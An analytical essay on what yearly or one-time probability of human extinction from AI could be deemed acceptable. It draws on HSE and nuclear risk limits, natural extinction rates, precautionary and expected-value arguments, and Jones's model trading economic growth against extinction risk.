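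The nuclear comparison supports a stricter limit for extinction than for a meltdown, but it doesn't determine how much stricter. Russell makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, but if a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. His starting point is also stricter than the American benchmark, which is severe core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Making that benchmark 10 to 100 times stricter would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

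The asteroid comparison is better support. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, according to a table in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). If one such impact in 17 killed everybody, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 100 million. Nobody knows the true fraction. Most impacts might not cause extinction, because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live (*Extinction of the human species*). The five great mass extinctions in the fossil record give a similar rate, slightly less than one per 100 million years.

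Russell has urged governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence from AI, NDTV reported. In a January 2026 session summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested that an AI system impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. Aviation regulators already set limits this way, allowing minor failures to happen more often than catastrophic ones.

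### The natural extinction rate as a benchmark

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and a list of dangers might leave out something nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid the problem by working from how long humans have survived. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, which makes the chance of surviving for *t* years

$$P = e^{-\mu t}$$

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a rate of 1 in 870,000 per year.

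Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long early humans took to become able to study their own past. In the simplest model, correcting for this bias moved the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias was severe only when that ability took a long and almost fixed time to develop, which they find implausible. The fossil record of other species is also consistent with their bounds. The highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 per year.

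To be sure that AI adds no more extinction risk than nature does, a regulator would need a lower bound on the natural rate, which humanity's record of survival cannot provide. The published figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far below them. If it is 1 in 100 million, a limit of 1 in 870,000 would let AI impose more than a hundred times the natural risk.

A regulator could instead copy the NRC, which aimed to keep the risk from a nuclear plant within 0.1% of comparable background risks. Taking 0.1% of the three bounds gives 1 in 14 million, 1 in 87 million and 1 in 870 million. The two stricter results are close to the ends of Russell's range, although they are subject to the same uncertainty about the true rate.

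People also probably don't *accept* the natural risk in the sense that matters here. They get nothing in return for it and have mostly been unable to prevent it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think reducing it may be worthwhile even though it is so low.

Their bounds exclude human-made dangers, which they think are probably greater. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, which exceeds even HSE's ceiling for individual risk. The crisis would be a poor precedent for AI, since the people exposed to the risk had no say in it.

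### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Below the ceiling, the ALARP cost test applies, and it needs a value for a life. HSE's figure in 2008 was about £1.65 million, and £2 million is a convenient round number. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, so its value is

$$8\text{ billion} \times \frac{1}{1\text{ million}} \times £2\text{ million} = £16\text{ billion}$$

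With a disproportion factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £160 billion on it. The 0.1% reduction that Gowers discusses would be worth £16 trillion without that factor. Both sums count only people alive today.

The first sum looks less odd as £2 per person for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of death, the kind of small payment the method was built on. The method fails for large risks. Removing a 10% chance of extinction would be worth £200,000 per person, which is more than most people in the world own, and the total would be many times what the world produces in a year. Even for small risks, a British value is questionable in countries where people have much less to spend on safety. Lower local values would shrink the total, but only by giving less weight to deaths in poor countries.

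ALARP also conflicts with the strictest limits. Tightening the limit from Russell's 1 in 100 million to 1 in 800 billion would save about 80 lives per year on average, worth £160 million, or £1.6 billion with the disproportion factor. If meeting the stricter limit meant giving up a technology worth trillions, the stricter limit would fail the cost test. Anyone who still prefers it must think that extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

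### How the estimates compare

Developers and their staff have put the chance of catastrophe far above all these limits. Axios reported that Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes an interview in which Russell said that the heads of AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%. Some of those figures, including Dario Amodei's 25%, were for events broader than extinction.

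Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is easier to use because he named both an event and a period. Spread evenly over the decade, it is roughly 1% per year.

| Starting point | Limit per year | Average deaths per year at the limit | How far 1% per year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 times |
| Natural extinction, loosest bound | 1 in 14,000 | about 570,000 | 140 times |
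| Natural extinction, tightest bound | 1 in 870,000 | about 9,200 | 8,700 times |
| Individual risk, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10,000 times |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million times |
| F-N line, slope of −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 8 billion times |

Russell's comparisons vary. Koch reported him as saying that the world is off by a factor of 10 million. That figure comes from comparing a 1-in-10 chance, with no stated period, to a yearly limit. Spreading the chance over a decade reduces the factor to one million. He told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

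Even the loosest limit in the table allows a total risk of only about 0.1% over ten years. A 0.5% estimate of the chance of extinction in the next decade is much more optimistic than Hubinger's, but it is still five times that limit. Such personal judgments cannot prove that AI breaks a limit, but anyone who believes them and keeps building AI is accepting a far higher risk than dangerous industries are allowed to impose on the public.

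Developers rarely publish a limit of their own that could go in the table. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger particular safety measures.

The strictest limit in the table is 80 million times tighter than the loosest, yet both come from the same British agency, HSE. They nearly agree at the scale HSE designed them for. If an accident would always kill the same 100 people, HSE's individual ceiling and its F-N line both allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. For larger groups, the F-N line becomes stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, while the individual ceiling stays the same. Few industrial accidents are large enough for the two limits to differ much, so regulators could use both without deciding which mattered more.

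Limiting extinction risk requires a choice between types of criterion, and that choice is partly moral. Koessler and colleagues observe that an organisation's choice may reflect an ethical view, such as a concern for utility, fairness or human rights, but that organisations rarely make that view explicit. An individual limit gives each person a claim to protection, while an F-N curve also accounts for how many people die together. HSE describes another approach, which requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. This approach sets no numerical limit, so a company could comply by using the best known alignment methods and still leave a 10% risk of extinction.

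### A yearly limit or a limit per decision

All the limits in the table are yearly rates, which suit hazards that continue at a fairly steady level, such as a running reactor or the asteroids near Earth. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) notes that other risks make more sense as the risk of a one-time event, such as the creation of a technology. Developing superintelligence may be such an event.

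Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone when its developer switches it on, and is harmless afterwards if people survive. In that year, the risk exceeds every limit in the table. Averaged over a century, it is 1 in 10,000 per year, which just meets HSE's ceiling for individuals. A developer could therefore easily evade a yearly limit by averaging the risk over many years, unless the regulator forbids it.

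A company might release a misaligned system this year that causes a disaster five years later. Under a yearly limit, the danger would count toward the fifth year, when it could be too late to withdraw the system. With a limit per decision, the company would have to count all the future risk from the release before going ahead.

But a limit per decision requires defining a decision. A company could divide one launch into ten steps and claim ten allowances, and rival companies could each claim one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives Britain's nuclear limits per plant-year, so each new plant adds an allowance. This can work when plants in different places mostly endanger different people. But all AI developers whose systems could cause extinction endanger the same eight billion people, so their allowances add up.

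The officials who certified Concorde set a total risk for the aircraft and divided it among the possible failures. A regulator could likewise allow a total risk of 1 in a million for the whole transition to superintelligence. If it expected 100 dangerous launches by all companies combined, each could carry a risk of 1 in 100 million. Russell's figure is also 1 in 100 million, but per year instead of per launch. If there were more launches than expected, the regulator would have to lower the limit for each remaining launch or stop further launches. It would still need a yearly limit for systems already in use, since those could fail at any time.

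### What the objections leave standing

Most of the objections concern extrapolation, and they are strong enough to rule out 1 in 800 billion as a serious target. They do little to weaken the case for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, because that figure needs no extrapolation. If a person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by AI each year, they face twice the risk that HSE would normally let a chemical plant impose, however many other people would die too.

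The ceiling assumes that people get something in return for the risk. Koch reported Russell's view that people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear. A much larger benefit might justify a looser limit for AI, but that case would have to be made separately. Without it, a limit looser than 1 in 10,000 would give people less protection from extinction than they have from ordinary industrial accidents.

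There are good reasons to set a lower limit, but they don't determine how much lower. HSE's framework calls for more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Extinction is the extreme case of both. Russell's 1 in 100 million is defensible on these grounds, but so are 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion.

HSE can also judge an activity unacceptable without comparing a probability with a limit. It considers a ban when a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable precaution would work. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 on these grounds, because it causes cancer and vaporises so easily that exposure is very hard to prevent. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence describes a similar lack of control. HSE says such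 bans are rare. The ban on 2-naphthylamine was easier to maintain because industry had alternatives.

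## The case for zero tolerance and the replies

Some people would go further than Britain did with 2-naphthylamine and forbid anyone from deliberately taking any risk of extinction, however good the controls. If they are right, every limit in the previous table is too loose, even 1 in 800 billion per year. Some of them object that nobody agreed to bear the risk, which raises the separate question of who may set a limit. The other arguments for zero tolerance are that risks accumulate, that extinction is permanent, and that it would prevent many future lives.

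### Risks that add up

A post on the forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, makes the accumulation argument roughly as follows:

1. If it is reasonable to risk extinction once for some benefit, it will be reasonable to do so again later.
2. If people keep taking such risks, extinction becomes nearly certain.
3. It is not reasonable to make extinction nearly certain.
4. People must therefore stop taking such risks at some point.
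5. If they plan to stop later, they can postpone again when the time comes, so they must stop now.

The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving to collect all the money is about 1 in 83 million.

Step 2 is simple arithmetic. If each year carries the same chance *p* of extinction, the chance of extinction within *n* years is

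$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Yearly risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 10,000 years | Years until the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost certain | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE's ceiling for the public) | 1% | 63% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in a million (HSE's lower boundary) | 0.01% | 1% | about 690,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's proposal) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | about 69 million |

The philosopher Toby Ord was one of the researchers who used humanity's long survival to estimate the natural risk of extinction. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he puts that risk at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, and the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6. He counts any permanent destruction of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, including a collapse or tyranny from which people never recover. If every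 century carried a 1 in 6 risk, humanity would probably suffer such a catastrophe within four centuries.

Ord does not conclude that the risk has to be zero. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he describes a goal he calls existential security. *What is existential security* explains that humanity would reach this goal if the yearly risk either kept falling or stayed extremely low and roughly stable.

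If the risk falls fast enough, the total chance of extinction can stay small forever, because it is never more than the sum of the risks in each period. Suppose humanity runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 this century and halves it every century afterwards. The total stays below 1 in 500 however long people survive. If the risk instead were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, extinction would still be certain eventually, although the chance would take more than 10<sup>43</sup> years to reach 63%. A low but stable risk only delays extinction, as the last row of the table shows.

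A regulator could turn this into a *lifetime budget*, the total risk of extinction that people may deliberately take over the whole future. Each generation could use part of whatever remained. If the budget were 1 in 500, a single gamble at Hubinger's 10% would take fifty times the permitted risk.

The lifetime budget answers step 5 of the argument, because people can adopt a rule today that limits the total risk while still allowing some now. The mathematics is sound, but the post has a point about human behaviour. The budget would be very hard to enforce, because no generation can force its successors to respect it and a developer who wants an exception can always say that its case is special.

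A commenter on the post disputed step 1 instead, arguing that if a developer succeeds in building safe superintelligence, it could bring lasting safety with no further gambles. This may be true of the last system in the series, but it is less convincing for earlier ones, since Christiano expects each generation of AI to help build a more capable one, and several of those might be dangerous.

The accumulation argument also proves too much if it is applied to every source of risk, because natural risks accumulate too. At the tightest published upper bound on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity would have an even chance of dying out from natural causes within about 600,000 years. Eventual extinction may be close to certain whatever is decided about AI, so the argument has to be about how much danger people add, and how soon.

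### Ruin and infinite harm

A gambler who loses everything cannot play the next round, even if the odds would have favoured him. Probability theorists call this *ruin*. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use it to defend a rule against risking irreversible global harm. Their reasoning goes:

1. Extinction lasts forever, so the harm it does is infinite.
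2. The gains from any technology are finite.
3. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every finite gain.
4. Nobody should therefore take an action that could cause extinction, whatever its benefits.

They were writing about genetically modified crops, but their argument would apply at least as well to a misaligned superintelligence. They also hold that losing everyone is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, because the survivors of a partial disaster can recover. Their rule requires whoever proposes an action to show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe.

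Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would let governments judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident stays local. They give a similar answer to the objection that the rule would stop anyone from crossing a road, since one pedestrian's accident does not spread to everyone else.

Taleb and colleagues think that doubt about a model calls for more caution, because it makes extreme outcomes more likely as well as mild ones. In the dispute about p(doom), this implies that someone who distrusts a forecast of 1% should allow for a true figure of 10% as well as 0.1%.

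The step from infinite harm to a ban is much weaker. Premise 2 is doubtful, because a benefit can last as long as a harm. A technology that prevented extinction would have a benefit as large as the loss from extinction. Infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare two dangerous options. If building AI and not building it both carry some chance of extinction, the expected harm of both is infinite, even if one chance is 50% and the other is one in a billion. The natural fix is to choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction, but that may be the one with the new technology.

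The rule is also less strict than an infinite harm would require. Near-certainty of safety leaves some chance of disaster, and by premise 3 that chance should still outweigh everything. Taleb and colleagues allow that people can treat some risks as practically zero, such as the vast number of natural variations that the Earth has survived over three billion years. This is sensible, but it sets a threshold above zero without giving a number.

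### Whether precaution forbids everything

Precautionary principles vary widely in what they require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but it does not ban any activity. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

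In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. A government that bans a genetically modified crop to avoid unknown harms, for example, may leave people without cheap food. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign.

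Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This answers many of his examples well. If one option might kill everyone and the other might kill thousands, people following a rule against extinction would avoid the first. They would lack a clear answer only when every option carries a real chance of extinction.

So Sunstein's objection works against a ban on dangerous AI only if the world without such AI is also in danger of extinction. The LessWrong post suggests that nuclear war and climate change might pose that danger. The commenter who disagreed thought the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI was "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future, and would probably stay so for decades. If the commenter is right, Taleb's rule clearly implies that dangerous AI should not be built for now.

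### A narrower rule against catastrophe

Sunstein has since explored a more limited form of precaution in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which covers cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. Sunstein asks what basis anyone could have for putting the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 20%, 40% or 60%.

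One rule for such cases is *maximin*, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million might take the first option, but someone with no idea of the odds would do better to take the second.

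Gardiner adapts three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about the extra gains they give up, and the worst outcome must be one they can hardly accept. He also requires the threat to be realistic, so that maximin does not rule out every activity for which someone can imagine a disaster.

AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well, but the second is harder to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by ruling it out. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. A government following this approach might take elaborate precautions against a catastrophe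 without accepting every sacrifice needed to avoid it.

Whether maximin is reasonable for AI therefore depends on the precaution. A permanent ban would give up everything advanced AI might achieve, as extinction would, while a ten-year pause would give up only ten years of it. The pause comes much closer to satisfying Gardiner's second condition, although people whom a new medicine would have saved during those years would have good reason to care about the loss. Weighing those deaths against extinction is a matter for economic models of acceptable risk.

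Maximin also ignores probabilities, so if extinction is a realistic outcome both with AI and without it, the worst cases are equal and the rule cannot choose between the two. It is less reasonable, too, when the probabilities are better known. Sunstein gives the example of a terrible outcome whose probability is between 0.02% and 0.05%. A regulator who knew this and still refused to consider any benefit would be extremely risk-averse. Published estimates for AI range from effectively zero to 99.99%, so this second objection is weak for now.

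Past uses of these arguments give some reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops could meet his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein now finds both examples badly out of date. Taleb and colleagues would answer that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. Their logic is right, but it also means that almost no amount of good experience with a technology would count against their rule.

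### The number of lives that extinction would prevent

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives survival enormous weight without making the harm infinite. His argument needs these premises:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, a vast number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives matter as much as the lives of people today.
3. The value of an action is its *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added together.
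4. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is therefore worth more than almost any benefit to people alive now.

In a passage quoted by Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom conservatively values the future at more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, or ten million billion. He then considers a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million:

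$$10^{16} \times \frac{1}{100\text{ million}} = 100\text{ million lives}$$

This is also the yearly risk that Russell proposed as a limit. Running that risk for a year means an expected loss of 80 lives if only people alive today count, and 100 million with Bostrom's figure. Someone who accepts all four premises would find Russell's limit horrifying unless taking the risk greatly reduced other dangers.

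That exception makes the argument a poor basis for zero tolerance. Bostrom's abstract refers to reductions in *net* existential risk, and his rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Suppose that other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction over the next century. Switching on a new AI system carries a 2% chance of causing extinction, but if the system works, it removes four-fifths of the other danger. The total risk falls from 5% to about 3%, so under maxipok the developer should switch it on. If the system would remove only one-fifth of the other danger, the total would rise to nearly 6%, and the developer should leave it off.

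Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. One reason comes from a model on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog, in which the risk is the same every century. If it is 20%, humanity can expect to survive only about five centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of a single century. People who expect high risk in every future century should therefore think there is less to save.

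Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the danger falls after the present period, which Ord thinks might happen. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period when it invented nuclear weapons, and that these few centuries may be the most crucial in its history. The case for astronomical stakes therefore depends on reaching something like existential security, as does the reply to the accumulation argument.

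Some people who put great weight on the far future also reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects can rival reducing existential risk in expected value. If so, a small increase in risk might be worth accepting to make the future much better, not only to make it safer.

### Tiny probabilities and vast values

Premise 3 of Bostrom's argument causes problems when the numbers become extreme. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10<sup>50,000</sup>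 years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a tiny drop in the probability of a good outcome, no matter how much better the outcome becomes.
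- A *reckless* theory will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. Unless a theory is timid, some larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. The devil can repeat this trade until the chance is as small as he likes. If "better than" is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first, and a theory that accepts this is reckless.

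Zero tolerance is an extreme form of timidity, because it refuses to give up any chance of survival for any gain. Expected value theory can support such a refusal only if there is an upper limit to how good the future could be. Count extinction as zero, and suppose that the future without the gamble would have a value *v* and the best possible future would have a value *M*. Refusing a risk *r* of extinction for every possible gain then makes sense only if

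$$v \geq (1-r)M$$

Anyone who rejects a one-in-a-million risk whatever the benefit must therefore think that the future expected without that risk is at least 99.9999% as good as the best possible one. Rejecting every risk above zero implies that this future could not be improved at all. A person can avoid this result by treating the ban as a moral rule instead of a calculation, but then the vast number of future lives is no longer the reason for the ban.

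By contrast, anyone who follows Bostrom's calculations without limit would let almost 100 million people die to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Most people would refuse, but Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks they should be less sure. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or pay for research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He uses *fanaticism* to mean the view that a large enough prize makes the gamble the better choice, however small the chance of winning. His arguments for this view don't assume expected value theory.

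One of them arises if additional happy lives are worth less and less as the total value in the world approaches a ceiling. The value of saving future generations would then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, and an official deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology might have to consult an Egyptologist. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he defends the argument against two later critics. Beckstead and Thomas list a similar dependence on remote events among the drawbacks of timidity. They also find serious problems with recklessness, including that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. Taleb's use of infinite harm works the same way, with a loss in place of a payoff.

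Wilkinson also warns against relying on intuition about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance of a false match. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people misjudge a 1% risk this badly, their intuitions about the difference between one in a billion and zero are probably unreliable too.

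In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. That seems a reasonable response to the devil, but a regulator who stops multiplying when the numbers get too large cannot then use 10<sup>16</sup> future lives to defend a limit of zero.

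### The danger of not building AI

People who want to minimise total risk have to compare the danger of AI with the danger of doing without it. The LessWrong post allows two exceptions to the ban on risking extinction. One is an AI system that convincingly lowers the total risk, for example by helping countries reduce their nuclear arsenals. The other is a case where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The post treats both as possibilities that still need investigation.

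The accumulation argument can also favour building AI. If the world without AI faces the same risk of extinction every year, extinction is eventually certain. A single gamble that could end that risk for good would then give humanity a better chance of lasting survival, even if it were very likely to fail. This reasoning would justify almost anything if it were the only route to safety.

But a developer can also wait. Suppose a superintelligent system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if its developer switched it on today, and would end all other extinction risks if it worked. Suppose also that those other risks total 0.1% per year, and that research cuts the AI risk by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by two percentage points and adds only about 0.1 points of other risk. On these assumptions, the best time to switch the system on is after 14 years,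 when the AI risk has fallen below 0.5%.

The answer depends heavily on the other risks. If they are only natural hazards, at no more than 1 in 870,000 per year, the developer should wait about 44 years, until the AI risk is below roughly 1 in 170,000. The calculation covers only survival, not anything else people might gain or lose by waiting. Even so, it shows why someone who cared only about preventing extinction could still accept a limit well above zero. It also shows that a 10% gamble is hard to defend on grounds of survival while research is still making AI safer.

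Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts p(doom) above 95%, would accept much worse odds than these. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would take a powerful AI system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could carry out a "pivotal" task. He means a task drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he adds that he doesn't advocate it. His standard for success is similarly low: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

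Yudkowsky offered this bargain mainly to show how hard he thinks the problem is. He was answering people who thought he demanded perfect safety, and he suspected that a developer who got the risk below 50% could get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. The bargain also depends on his view that if the leading developers held back, others would soon be able to build the same thing, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. A 50% chance of disaster is a large improvement for someone who expects almost certain death otherwise, but an appalling risk for someone who thinks governments could enforce a halt.

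Taleb and colleagues would reject the bargain. They compare such arguments to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and warn that a new intervention to cure a danger often creates another. They would rather remove the activity that causes the threat. This advice is strongest when the threat comes from AI itself, because the activity to remove is AI development. It helps less with a natural danger such as an asteroid, because there is no activity to stop and any defence would be a new intervention.

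### Which kinds of zero survive

A limit of exactly zero probability cannot work, because no one can prove that even scratching one's nose has no chance of setting off a chain of events that ends the world. Taleb and colleagues count that risk as practically zero, so even the strictest defenders of precaution tolerate some nonzero risk.

A ban on *adding* to the total risk is more defensible. Under this rule, a developer could release a dangerous system only if humanity would be at least as likely to survive with it as without it. The rule fits Bostrom's argument and most of what is sound in the argument from accumulation. It also has an obvious loophole, because a developer can make any system look acceptable by predicting a bleak enough future without it. To close this loophole, a regulator would have to demand the same quality of evidence for the dangers a system would supposedly remove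 as for the system's own safety. The comparison would also have to include waiting to build the system as well as never building it.

A ban that lasts until developers meet stated conditions holds up best against the replies. The case for it requires only a realistic threat of extinction, no reliable way to show that the threat is small, and a level of harm from delay that people can bear. It doesn't depend on infinite harm, a count of future lives or an agreed p(doom). The ban would become hard to justify if the world faced another extinction risk that only advanced AI could remove, and if that risk were growing faster than researchers could make AI safe. Nobody has shown that this is the case.

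Such a ban allows no risk from the forbidden systems while it lasts, but the conditions for ending it cannot require zero risk. If they require near-certainty that the systems are safe, someone has to decide whether that means a remaining risk of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

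## Weighing extinction against the benefits of AI

A large enough benefit from AI might justify a limit looser than HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year. Several researchers have tried to calculate the highest one-time risk of extinction that the benefits would justify. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions.

### Growth against survival

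The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run an advanced AI system for as many years as it likes. (A journal published the paper in 2024.) Each year raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. If *u*(*c*) is the well-being that consumption *c* brings, society should choose *T* to maximise

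$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Running the system slightly longer adds growth worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. It also costs a chance δ of losing everything, which is worth δ × *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the two are equal:

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is around $10 million for an American aged 40 with perhaps 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

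So AI is worth starting only if the growth rate, *g*, is more than six times the yearly risk, δ. With growth of 10% a year, the yearly risk must be below about 1.7%, which is roughly 170 times HSE's ceiling for members of the public. A yearly risk of 1% requires growth of more than 6%, whereas American growth has averaged 2% over the past 150 years.

At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio *g*/δ is 5 and society should never start. At 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should run the system until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and also how averse people are to risk. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

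With log utility, consumption must grow by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, for *v* to rise by 4. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, so it rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows by only 57%.

| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
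|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but published forecasts fall on both sides of his dividing line. Hubinger estimates roughly 1% per year. Christiano estimates 4% for the next year, though for loss of control rather than extinction.

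### Why longer lives change the answer

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. If humanity survives it, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the possibility that AI improves medicine enough to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

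| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so one can be traded off directly against the other in the model.

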